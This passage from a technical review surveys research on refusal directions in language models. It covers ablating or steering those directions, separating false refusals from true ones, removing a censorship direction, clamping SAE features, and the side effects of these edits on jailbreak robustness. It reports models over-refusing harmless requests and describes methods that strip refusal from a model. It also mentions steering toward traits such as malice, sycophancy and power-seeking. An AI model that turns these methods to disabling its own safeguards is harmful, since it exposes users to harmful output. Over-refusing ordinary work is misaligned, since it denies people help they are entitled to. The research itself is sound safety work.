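Joad and colleagues checked whether topic could explain the differences among their 11 directions. They had a language model label the subject of each non-compliant prompt and sorted the labels into 18 domains. Politics and law appeared in all 11 groups, and technology and health in ten. The largest domain, violence and weapons, made up 12% of the prompts. Topic alone therefore does not define the groups. It could still contribute to the angles between directions, because the formula depends on how common each topic is in a group, not just on whether it appears.

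In a second test, Joad and colleagues kept each prompt's topic but changed the rationale, meaning the reason the model gives for refusing. They had a language model rewrite each group's 32 prompts to invite a different kind of refusal. They then computed a new direction from the rewritten prompts and used it to steer Gemma on 50 harmful requests.

| Change in the prompts | Refusals with the intended rationale, unsteered | After steering |
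|---|---|---|
| Safety to missing ability | 6 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| Safety to missing information | 14 | 11 |
| Safety to unsupported format | 6 | 5 |
| Missing information to safety | 26 | 33 |
| Missing ability to safety | 26 | 31 |
| Unsupported format to safety | 26 | 30 |

The clearest effect is in the top row. For example, steering changed the response to a question about human taxidermy from an objection that it was illegal to a statement that an AI cannot perform physical actions. The increases in the bottom three rows are small enough to be due to chance, and two of the six changes had no positive effect. The experiment also compares steering only with the unsteered model, so it does not show how well the directions from the original prompts would have worked. It shows that a direction can carry a rationale independently of topic in at least one case, but not that the two are generally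 separable.

### What single neurons add

Directions in the residual stream combine the outputs of many neurons. An MLP neuron computes one number from the activation and adds a fixed vector, scaled by that number, to the residual stream. Researchers long held that individual neurons mix unrelated concepts, which is one reason they turned to sparse autoencoders.

Recent evidence challenges that view. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely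 contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

If this holds generally, much of the mixing of unrelated concepts arises when many neurons write to a residual stream that has fewer dimensions than there are features. Editing selected neurons could then avoid some of the interference caused by editing a direction. However, Cammarata's estimate treats positive and negative values separately, so one neuron may represent a different feature for each sign, as in the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂. Deleting such a neuron would remove both features.

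Harm, refusal and topic are also related concepts, which makes these findings less useful for safety edits. A neuron that responds only to requests for poisons has a single function, but that function combines harm with chemistry. Even if each neuron has only one function, many neurons may contribute to the same one. Maskey and colleagues replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output on a prompt that the model had answered. Even the most effective heads reversed only 3 of 49 over-refusals. Attention heads are different components from MLP neurons, but the result suggests that the decision to refuse is widely distributed.

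### What geometry cannot show without intervention

Angles and clusters describe how activations differ, but the effect of an edit depends on how later layers process that difference. In Maskey and colleagues' first dataset, a cosine of 0.41 implies that ablating the true-refusal direction at that layer removes about 17% (0.41²) of the average over-refusal shift, yet global ablation cut the over-refusal rate by more than half. A modest change in activations can switch many borderline prompts from refusal to compliance, and the cosine does not measure how many prompts are borderline.

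A cosine of zero between two directions does not guarantee that they work independently, as Wollschläger and colleagues showed with perpendicular refusal directions. A preliminary report in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) finds that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. The angle between two directions at one layer does not measure those connections.

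Cosines are also symmetric, but the effects of edits may not be. Adding Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm and also makes it refuse. Adding their refusal direction makes it refuse but, if their interpretation is right, doesn't change its judgement. If so, an engineer could change refusal without changing the judgement of harm, but not the reverse. The cosine of 0.1 between the two directions can't show this asymmetry, so detecting it requires steering each direction and measuring both refusal and judgement.

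## Experiments that remove a direction

If a direction encoded only refusal, removing it would stop refusals and change nothing else. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues tested this on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In all of them, refusal depended largely on a single difference-in-means direction. Ablating it barely changed most benchmark scores but lowered TruthfulQA scores.

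Later experiments tested whether that loss came from real entanglement or from a poor estimate of the direction. They also tested whether one kind of refusal could be separated from another, which is harder.

### Why truthfulness suffered

A model can score well on TruthfulQA by knowing the facts or by being cautious. In their work on false refusal, Wang and colleagues added a refusal vector to Llama-2-7B alongside their main edit, and its score on the version with written answers rose from 45.3 to 64.6. Gemma 7B's score rose from 56.5 to 90.0. The models had learned no new facts but had become more conservative and more likely to decline, which raises TruthfulQA scores. Their perplexity and their scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, got worse. Removing refusal should therefore lower a model's TruthfulQA score, even if its knowledge is intact.

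This does not explain the whole loss, because Wollschläger and colleagues still found losses of 3.0–8.3 points across seven models with a multiple-choice version, in which the model cannot decline. Another possible cause is an imprecise direction, and the experiments on false refusal show how large that error can be.

### Separating false refusal from true refusal

Wang and colleagues used three sets of 128 prompts: harmful requests, harmless ones, and safe requests from OR-Bench-Hard that the model was inclined to refuse. From the average activations they computed two vectors:

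true refusal: v = mean of harmful − mean of harmless

false refusal: w = mean of falsely refused − mean of harmless

Ablating w in Llama-2-7B ended its false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, but the model then complied with 46.1% of harmful requests, up from 2.3%. The false-refusal vector evidently contained much of true refusal as well. To take out the shared part, Wang and colleagues subtracted the projection of w on the unit vector r = v/‖v‖:

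w′ = w − λ r(rᵀw)

With λ = 1, w′ is perpendicular to r. If u is w′ scaled to unit length, ablating u leaves the true-refusal reading unchanged at the point of the edit:

rᵀx′ = rᵀx − (rᵀu)(uᵀx) = rᵀx

The table shows how often Llama-2-7B complied after each edit. The last column covers 66 safe XSTest prompts that the model was especially likely to refuse.

| Vector ablated | Harmful requests | OR-Bench-Hard | Hard XSTest prompts |
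|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 14.8% | 13.6% |
| True refusal | 93.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| False refusal, as first computed | 46.1% | 100% | 90.0% |
| False refusal, orthogonalised | 3.1% | 65.6% | 57.6% |

The model's MMLU score fell only from 47.6 to 47.2. Before the edit, it treated a question about how to "kill the lights in my room" as a request for violence. Afterwards, it explained how to find the switch but still refused to write a password-cracking program.

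The separation is slightly less clean than the table suggests. The table's figures come from searching responses for stock refusal phrases. When Wang and colleagues instead used a trained classifier to judge responses to the harmful requests, compliance rose from 1.6% to 5.4%, or from about 2 prompts in 128 to about 7. Another table in their paper gives the final XSTest figure as 42.4%. The two XSTest figures add up to 100%, so one of them may be a refusal rate.

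### Partial orthogonalisation

Protecting true refusal makes false refusal harder to remove. Suppose the cosine between the false-refusal direction w and the true-refusal direction r is 0.8, and an activation contains only false refusal, at strength 1. Ablating the fully orthogonalised vector removes only the part of this activation that is perpendicular to r. A component of 0.8 remains along r, so the model may still refuse a safe request that shares features with harmful ones.

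Llama-2-7B behaved this way when asked how to cut the heads off some fish for cooking. With λ = 1, it refused on the grounds of safety and hygiene. A smaller λ leaves some of the overlap in w′, so ablation removes more false refusal but also some true refusal. For a starting cosine of 0.8, the geometry gives:

| λ | Cosine between w′ and r | Share of true refusal that ablation removes |
|---|---|---|
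| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 0.47 | 22% |
| 0 | 0.80 | 64% |

At λ = 0.8, Llama-2-7B agreed to help with the fish but warned that beheading could harm their health. At 0.6, it gave ordinary kitchen instructions, but it also outlined a shop extension that would set prices by customers' ethnicity, gender and apparent income, which it had declined to build at 0.8. These are single examples, but compliance with both harmful and safe requests generally rose as λ fell, while MMLU scores stayed flat.

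Llama-2-13B's compliance with harmful requests, by contrast, stayed low as λ fell, and Wang and colleagues conclude that its two vectors were already well separated. They suggest that heavy safety training may be the reason, since the original model complied with only 5.5% of the prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. However, a model this cautious could show the same pattern without separate vectors. If its threshold for refusing is very low, weakening refusal in general will make it comply with safe requests first and with clearly harmful ones only later.

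### Results on other models

Wang and colleagues repeated the edit with full orthogonalisation on five models. The first three result columns show compliance rates before and after the edit, and the last shows accuracy.

| Model | Harmful requests (%) | OR-Bench-Hard (%) | Hard XSTest prompts (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3.2 → 2.3 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 | 52.9 → 52.1 |
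| Llama-3 8B | 3.1 → 6.1 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 | 66.9 → 66.7 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.6 → 5.4 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 | 47.6 → 47.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.6 → 2.3 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 | 53.6 → 53.3 |
| Llama-2 70B | 2.3 → 0.8 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 | 63.8 → 63.4 |

The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU and ARC-Challenge by at most 1.1 points, with the largest drop on ARC-Challenge for Llama-3 8B. For comparison, adding Llama 2's standard safety instructions to the prompt lowered ARC-Challenge scores by 0.9–8.4 points.

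Removing the vector helped most on OR-Bench-Hard, which also supplied the prompts for finding it. On OKTest, a separate collection of safe questions, compliance changed by −1 to +6 points. A single vector evidently covers only some false refusals, as expected if they depend on the task.

Making the vectors perpendicular does not fully explain why true refusal survived. Wang and colleagues make each candidate vector perpendicular to the true-refusal vector from the same layer and token position, but they then ablate the chosen vector at every layer, and it may not be perpendicular to the true-refusal vectors from other layers or positions. In Llama-3 8B, the most effective false-refusal vectors came from much later layers than the true-refusal ones once λ reached 0.6, so some of the separation may come from acting at a different stage of processing.

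### Training a direction to do less damage

Orthogonalising protects one known concept, but an engineer can't list every ability that an edit might harm. Wollschläger and colleagues instead used gradient descent to train a direction that controls refusal, with a penalty for changing the model's responses to harmless prompts. The penalty is the KL divergence from the original model, averaged over a short response.

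They compared the trained direction with a difference-in-means direction from the same layer and the same data. The two controlled refusal about equally well under ablation, so the trained direction did not reduce damage simply by being weaker. The TruthfulQA scores were:

| Model | Unedited | Difference-in-means ablated | Trained direction ablated | Share of loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 47.8 | 51.4 | 45% |
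| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 52.8 | 56.7 | 47% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 48.7 | 51.0 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 42.9 | 44.0 | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.5 | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 58.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 63.3 | 67.9 | 61% |

Using the trained direction avoided 40% of the loss on average, so at least that much of the damage came from the estimate. The figure varies too much between models to apply generally.

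The losses were smaller on other benchmarks, and usually smaller still with the trained direction. In Llama 3 8B, ablating the difference-in-means direction cut MMLU from 58.1 to 55.5, while ablating the trained direction left it nearly unchanged at 58.2. But Gemma 2 2B lost 1.2 points on MMLU with the trained direction and only 0.2 with difference-in-means, and Qwen 2.5 3B did slightly worse with the trained direction on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge.

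### Refusal cones

The search also showed that a model has more than one direction that controls refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues looked for sets of perpendicular unit vectors b₁, …, b_N such that every combination

a₁b₁ + … + a_N b_N, with no aᵢ negative and at least one positive

also controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is a cone. The weights cannot be negative because a negative weight could oppose refusal instead of strengthening it. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their activations have more room for distinct directions (5,120 dimensions in the 14B model, against 1,536 in the 1.5B model).

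A cone does not by itself show that refusal has several mechanisms, because a single direction could produce the same result. Suppose a model uses only the direction d = (b₁ + b₂)/√2, midway between two perpendicular vectors. Ablating either vector halves the activation's strength along d, and ablating any mixture of the two with positive weights removes more than half. If halving the strength is enough to stop a refusal, every direction in the two-dimensional cone will appear to control refusal. If d is instead an equal mix of N perpendicular vectors, ablating one of them removes only 1/N of the strength, which would also explain why the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as its dimension grew.

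### Perpendicular directions that affect each other

To find separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues needed directions that do not affect each other anywhere in the network. Perpendicular directions can fail this test because ablating one can change the other in later layers. Suppose an activation has strength 3 along one refusal direction and strength 1 along a second, perpendicular one, and the next layer adds max(0, a − 1) to the second strength, where a is the first. Without an edit, the second strength rises from 1 to 3. Ablating the first direction sets a to 0, so the next layer adds nothing and the second strength stays at 1.

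Wollschläger and colleagues' criterion of representational independence excludes such pairs. It requires that ablating either direction leave the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. In practice this holds only approximately, partly because ablation shortens the activation and so slightly changes its cosine similarity with other directions. The team trained new directions with a penalty on the squared changes in cosine similarity, averaged over the first 90% of layers.

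A search found several directions that barely affected one another or the difference-in-means direction. Each had a much larger effect on refusal than a random vector, though directions found later tended to be weaker. In Gemma 2 2B, the effects accumulated when several were ablated together. Combining difference-in-means directions from different layers did not increase the effect in this way, which suggests that the independent directions capture different parts of refusal. However, the independent directions were all trained on the same target responses, so they may not be entirely distinct mechanisms.

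This means orthogonalisation does not guarantee that true refusal stays intact. A false-refusal vector perpendicular to one true-refusal vector may still overlap with another, or affect true refusal in later layers. Wang and colleagues' safety tests are therefore better evidence that true refusal survived than the fact that the vectors are perpendicular.

### Political censorship and factual knowledge

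In experiments on censorship, removing a direction succeeds if the model then answers truthfully. Many models developed in China refuse or deflect questions about events such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (March 2026), Frank extracted a political-sensitivity direction from 24 sensitive prompts and 24 matched controls on other subjects, then removed it from four models. Frank concludes that three of them (GLM-4-9B, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini) then answered accurately, while the fourth, Qwen3-8B, made up facts.

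For the three successful models, human coders classified 32 responses under each condition:

| Response | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 15 | 17 |
| Partly factual | 5 | 7 |
| Fabricated or empty | 5 | 4 |
| Evasive | 6 | 4 |

Two more accurate answers are weak evidence that removing the direction restored anything. These models already answered most of the questions at least partly, and Phi-4-mini is a Microsoft model with little political censorship to remove. The result is better evidence that removing the direction left factual knowledge intact, since no response described the wrong event.

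In Qwen3-8B, removing the political direction ended the refusals but severely damaged factual accuracy. Of 96 responses, 39% described the wrong event, 20% gave the wrong date, 19% were garbled, and only 1% were accurate. Some replaced Tiananmen with Pearl Harbor. A benchmark that counted only refusals would have scored this as a success. When the safety-refusal direction was removed from the same model, no responses described the wrong event. Frank takes this as evidence that political sensitivity is entangled with factual knowledge in this model.

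Two features of the experiment leave room for other explanations. The edit in Qwen3-8B was much stronger than ordinary ablation. It had the form

x′ = x − αr(rᵀx)

with α between 2 and 20. A value of 1 removes the component along r, so a value of 8 reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Such a push could damage facts that true removal would spare. The safety direction did not cause the same errors in the same series of tests, but the size of the push also depends on how strongly each direction is present in the prompts.

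The direction probably also included some of what distinguishes Chinese history from other subjects, because the sensitive prompts were about China and the controls were not. Qwen3-8B still made up facts after Frank removed components related to mathematics, coding, reasoning, writing and safety from it, but Frank did not target historical knowledge. The other three models made no wrong-event errors on the same prompts, so Qwen3-8B may well be more entangled. A direction built from matched questions about the same events would be a fairer test.

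Frank also found that small samples can be misleading. In another model, Yi-1.5-9B, the cosine between the political and safety directions was 0.83 when Frank estimated the safety direction from 8 pairs of prompts, but 0.06 with 120 pairs. Frank recommends using at least 60–90 pairs to compare directions.

### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B

Gemma 2 9B refuses both to help with weapons and to reveal its system prompt. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (November 2026), Khindkar and Povarova tested whether these two kinds of refusal can be separated. They derived one direction by comparing harmful requests with neutral questions, and another by comparing questions about the model itself with neutral questions. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.25. For each direction, they then switched off the 250 most closely associated sparse-autoencoder features in a middle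 layer.

| Features removed | Refusals of harmful requests | Refusals of questions about the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harmful content | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with self-reference | 95% | 35% |

Random features had no effect, and the model still answered neutral questions. Each kind of refusal can therefore be changed without changing the other, at least when refusal is measured by looking for refusal phrases.

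There was less separation when a language model judged the content of the responses. Removing the self-reference features cut formal refusals from 65% to 40% but raised deflections from 35% to 50%, so deflections replaced most of the lost refusals. The average compliance score rose by only 0.20 on a five-point scale, with a 95% interval that included zero. For harmful content the rise was 0.85, and the interval excluded zero.

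The separation also depended on depth in the network. Near the end, removing the harmful-content features weakened both kinds of refusal by similar amounts. The leading features early in the network concern procedures and chemical reactions, while those near the end concern apologies and warnings. The two kinds of refusal may therefore start from different judgements but share the later processing that words the reply.

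A test of wording supports the same conclusion. Adding the harmful-content direction to questions about the model made it refuse in safety language, which rose from 2.55 to 10.37 words or phrases per 100 tokens. Adding the self-reference direction to harmful requests raised the rate of vocabulary about being an AI from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. Khindkar and Povarova call the first effect an order of magnitude larger, but the absolute increase is only about three times as large, and the two effects were measured with different word lists.

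These results need replication with more prompts. Khindkar and Povarova estimated each direction from 10 prompts per category, far fewer than Frank recommends, and ran each ablation test on at most 20. The random controls and a partial replication in Gemma 2 2B make it less likely that the wording effect is due to chance.

Broader experiments also suggest that different kinds of refusal share a common part. Joad and colleagues ablated each of their 11 directions from Gemma 2 9B and tested it on harmful requests it had previously refused. Ablating any single direction removed at most 14% of the refusals, while ablating a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds removed 81%. If each direction combines a common part with a specific part, as in the model described earlier, averaging explains this result because the specific parts largely cancel and the common part remains. But the low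 single-direction figures are hard to reconcile with another of their tests, in which ablating one safety direction removed most of Gemma's safety refusals.

### Which damage remained

Better estimates of the direction avoided most of the damage to true refusal in the Llama-2-7B experiment, nearly all the MMLU loss in Llama 3 8B and, on average, 40% of the TruthfulQA loss. In each case, the cruder estimate included something that the edit did not need to remove.

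The rest of the TruthfulQA loss is harder to attribute. When Wollschläger and colleagues increased the penalty on side effects in Qwen 2.5 3B, the damage shrank at first with little loss of control over refusal, but beyond a certain point the direction lost most of that control. One would expect this if refusal and other behaviour share some structure, although the search may also have missed a better direction. The damage also depends on the projection used to remove the direction. These experiments on single directions use orthogonal projections, and an oblique one such as LEACE might do less damage.

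Some of the remaining problem is disagreement about what should be removed. Llama-2-7B still refused to discuss fish heads after full orthogonalisation because the question shares a feature, violence, with requests the model should decline. A more accurate estimate of true refusal would still protect that feature. To fix the mistake, the model must use context to tell the two cases apart, and removing a fixed direction on every prompt cannot add that ability.

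## Experiments that add a direction, and methods that limit the damage

Ablation can only remove a behaviour, so a developer who wants a model to refuse more attacks or sound more supportive has to add a direction instead. Strong steering of this kind can do much more damage than ablation usually does, partly because it also changes the model's activations on inputs unrelated to the concept.

### What steering does to unrelated inputs

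Ablation changes an activation x by −r(rᵀx), so the size of the change depends on how strongly the concept is present, whereas steering changes every activation by the same amount, α. Suppose refusal has strength 6 in a request for help with a crime and 0 in a request for Python code. Ablation lowers the first by 6 and leaves the second unchanged. Steering with α = 6 raises both by 6, so the coding request now has the strength that the crime request had originally, and the crime request has a strength of 12, which may never have occurred in the later layers' inputs during training.

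Adding a large multiple of r also affects concepts perpendicular to r. In most current transformers, each attention component and MLP first rescales the activation to a standard length. If an activation has length 10 and steering adds a perpendicular vector of length 10, the new length is 14.1, so rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its usual strength. If the added vector has length 30, only 32% remains. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) cite earlier studies in which steering disrupted the usual distribution of activations and made models less fluent and less capable.

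### Amplifying a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) tried to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse more unsafe requests. They trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the activations after the sixth layer. In one response where the model refused to explain how to make a weapon, they found 52 features that were active on at least two tokens. For their main tests, they chose the feature that most increased refusals of unsafe prompts.

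They "clamped" this feature, which means fixing it at a chosen value c on every input. If f is the feature's natural strength and d its direction, the edit amounts to

x′ = x + (c − f)d

The push is therefore strongest where the feature is absent. The table compares clamping with using a system prompt to ask the model to consider safety. Wild Guard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many written to mislead the model.

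| Measure (%) | Unedited | Safety prompt | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused | 58.3 | 69.5 | 90.7 | 96.0 |
| Safe Wild Guard prompts refused | 6.0 | 18.1 | 40.6 | 68.4 |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 21.6 | 55.2 | 36.4 | 45.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8 | 68.0 | 58.6 | 36.0 |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0 | 67.2 | 60.1 | 53.8 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5 | 83.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 |

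O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the benchmark answers, so refusals did not cause the loss of accuracy. On MMLU, the steered model chose option C far more often than any other. Accuracy fell from 81% to 27% in high-school world history. It fell only from 35% to 30% in college mathematics, but it started just 10 points above the 25% expected from guessing.

In a control experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, amplifying a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious link to safety, could damage accuracy even more than amplifying refusal features. Much of the damage therefore seems to come from the method of amplifying features and not from anything special about refusal, although the researchers suggest that refusal features may be more entangled with general abilities than previously thought. The SAE itself does not explain the damage, since the model scored 66.5% on MMLU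 and 85.7% on GSM8K with the SAE in place and no feature clamped.

The strength of the edit matters a great deal. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, one refusal feature gave these results:

| Clamp value | Unsafe Wild Guard prompts refused (%) | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8 | 68.0 | 78.9 |
| 1.0 | 67.5 | 66.8 | 83.9 |
| 2.0 | 76.5 | 63.4 | 76.6 |
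| 2.5 | 80.0 | 59.1 | 60.7 |
| 3.0 | 82.2 | 53.1 | 7.1 |
| 4.0 | 84.5 | 40.0 | 0.4 |

Raising the steering strength from 2.5 to 3.0 increases refusal by about two points but lowers the GSM8K score by more than 50. This sudden drop is easier to explain by activations leaving their usual range than by a fixed overlap between refusal and arithmetic, which should cause a steadier decline. Gentle steering can be worthwhile. In Phi-3 Mini, clamping two refusal features at 4 cut the success rate of one automated attack from 54% to 13%, while MMLU fell only to 65.8% and GSM8K rose slightly. The paper doesn't report over-refusal at that setting.

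Another variant multiplied the feature's natural value instead of setting it to a constant, which should not affect inputs where the feature is zero. MMLU accuracy was still 67.7% at a factor of 100 but fell to 1.8% at 500. The feature must therefore have had small non-zero values on ordinary exam questions.

### Auto Steer against prompting

An alternative to steering is to ask the model for the behaviour. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) compares this with Auto Steer, a tool from the interpretability company Goodfire. Auto Steer takes a description such as "be humorous", generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds the SAE features that distinguish them, and sets a value for each feature.

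The experiment used 14 such descriptions and 171 MMLU questions, three from each subject. Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters wrote out their reasoning before answering, and a judge model scored the text from 1 to 5 for behaviour and coherence.

| Model and measure | Unsteered | Prompted | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| 8B, coherence | 4.57 | 4.63 | 2.24 | 2.52 |
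| 8B, accuracy | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| 70B, behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| 70B, coherence | 4.95 | 4.95 | 3.89 | 4.41 |
| 70B, accuracy | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger one, compared with no steering. Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. But prompting hardly changed behaviour in the 70B model, so the experiment doesn't show that prompting could match Auto Steer's effect with a smaller loss of accuracy. Sprejer and colleagues also tested Auto Steer only at its default strength, and O'Brien and colleagues' results suggest that a lower setting might have avoided much of the loss.

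The loss of accuracy varied widely between behaviours. Without steering, the 8B model's answers to exam questions were diplomatic but not humorous. Steering it to be diplomatic left accuracy at 61%, while steering it to be humorous cut accuracy to 32%. This fits the idea that steering is most harmful when the behaviour is absent from the input, although humour may also simply interfere with answering exam questions. Some of the measured loss may be due to formatting, because replies without a properly marked answer counted as wrong.

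### Persona vectors at run time and during training

A developer can also steer a model while training it. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) computed difference-in-means directions for character traits such as malice, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) and a tendency to make things up. They then fine-tuned two small open models on data that strengthened these traits and compared two ways of using the directions to prevent the change.

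The first method subtracted the vector whenever the fine-tuned model ran. This weakened the trait, but MMLU accuracy fell as the subtraction got stronger. The second method added the vector during fine-tuning and removed it afterwards. This limited the change in the trait and preserved MMLU accuracy better.

Adding a malice vector during fine-tuning can help prevent the model from becoming malicious. Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the training examples more likely. If the added vector already makes the model malicious enough to fit the examples, fitting them requires less change to the weights in that direction. The finished model then runs without the vector, so its activations stay closer to their usual range. MMLU is a narrow test of the damage, but Chen and colleagues used it for both methods, so the comparison is fair on that measure.

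The result also suggests that the loss of ability at run time is a poor measure of how entangled the trait and the abilities are. If malice and exam knowledge were inseparable, preventing malice during training should have reduced exam knowledge about as much as the run-time intervention did.

### Side effects on other safety behaviours

Benchmarks such as MMLU can miss changes in how a model treats its users. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five methods on three small models and 17 datasets. They used each method to make the models comply with harmful requests, reduce made-up answers or reduce social bias. They then measured what happened to everything else:

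entanglement = √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ′ − yᵢ)²]

Here yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the scores before and after steering on each of the n datasets outside the target area. The formula counts improvements as well as losses. Squaring gives large changes extra weight, so a 20-point change on one of 16 datasets produces an entanglement of 5 points even if the other 15 don't change.

Reasoning changed by less than 2% on this measure in all cases. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as sycophancy and needlessly prolonging a conversation, and in moral and political judgement. These exceeded 10% in Llama-3.1-8B and were around 5% in the other two models. A developer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed most of these changes.

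The side effects also differed between models. Steering against answers that contradict the supplied text moved Gemma-2-2B's political leaning to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Steering models to comply with harmful requests badly damaged moral judgement and increased bias in Llama, but barely affected either in Qwen-2.5-7B. A side effect in one model therefore doesn't establish a general link between the steered concept and the affected one.

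Two of the five methods use ablation and three add a direction. For compliance with harmful requests, the ablation methods achieved 4.5–9.4 units of intended effect per unit of entanglement, while the additive methods achieved less than 1. This test favours ablation, because the task was to remove refusal and the additive methods often barely worked. For reducing bias, one additive method had the best ratio in two of the three models.

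By default, Siu and colleagues filter out edits that too strongly change the model's output on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence. Without this filter, the intended effects on harmfulness and made-up answers were at least as strong, but entanglement often more than doubled.

### When refusals hold only for plain requests

A subtler kind of damage appears when the model comes under attack. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, tested five ways of reducing over-refusal in four small models. One was partial orthogonalisation, the method that Wang, Hu and colleagues developed for false refusals. After each edit, Goyal and Daumé tested harmful requests both in plain form and with jailbreak text in front. The table shows the results for partial orthogonalisation:

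| Model | OR-Bench-Hard answered (%) | MMLU (%) | Safe replies to plain harmful requests (%) | Safe replies under jailbreaks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43 → 100 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 52 → 87 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 → 92 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 35 → 55 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

The last result column shows a serious loss of safety, even though the edit looks successful in the first three. The other four methods also made every model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, though some weakened ordinary refusal as well. Partial orthogonalisation is a form of ablation, so ablating a direction can cause this problem too.

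A simple threshold can explain this pattern. Suppose a model refuses whenever its refusal reading exceeds 3. A plain harmful request has a reading of 8, the Python question 4 and a jailbreak 3.5. An edit that lowers every reading by 1.5 brings them to 6.5, 2.5 and 2. The model now answers the Python question and still refuses the plain harmful request, but it no longer refuses the jailbreak. No uniform reduction can fix the Python mistake without letting this jailbreak through, because the jailbreak started with a lower reading than the Python question.

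Goyal and Daumé found activations in Qwen-2.5-7B that fit this account. In a two-dimensional summary of one layer, harmful requests with jailbreak text lay much closer to harmless requests than harmful requests without it did. A second experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond refusal. Steering models to rely on supplied text over their own memory made them easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

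### Overlap with the refusal direction

Steering towards a trait that seems unrelated to safety can also weaken refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tested difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait and model, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. The paper attributes the weakened refusal to the geometry of the vectors.

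In five of the six models, the cosine between a trait's vector and the refusal direction predicted most of this effect. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 for the attack with the clearest results, so vectors pointing away from refusal made attacks more successful. The same vectors reduced false refusals, while a vector pointing towards refusal increased them. The smallest model, Qwen 3B, showed no such relationship (a correlation of 0.15). Each correlation appears to be based on only about nine vectors, judging by the reported significance levels.

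Projecting the refusal direction out of the steering vector, as Wang, Hu and colleagues did with their false-refusal vector, reduced the average change in attack success rate by only 15–25% in the five larger models. If the overlap between the two caused the whole effect, the projection should have restored the original rate. Their cosine can predict the effect well even if the overlap doesn't cause all of it, for example if vectors that oppose this refusal direction also tend to oppose others. Wollschläger and colleagues found several refusal directions, and also showed that later layers can change the activation's component along a refusal direction even after an edit perpendicular to it.

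Li and Kasneci therefore search for a better direction to remove. Their method, CAST, uses gradient descent to find one whose removal restores refusals of harmful prompts. The edited vector must have nearly the same effect on the intended trait and must not increase refusals of harmless prompts. They tested CAST on vectors for power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), with seven types of attack prompt.

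| Average attack success (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vector | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

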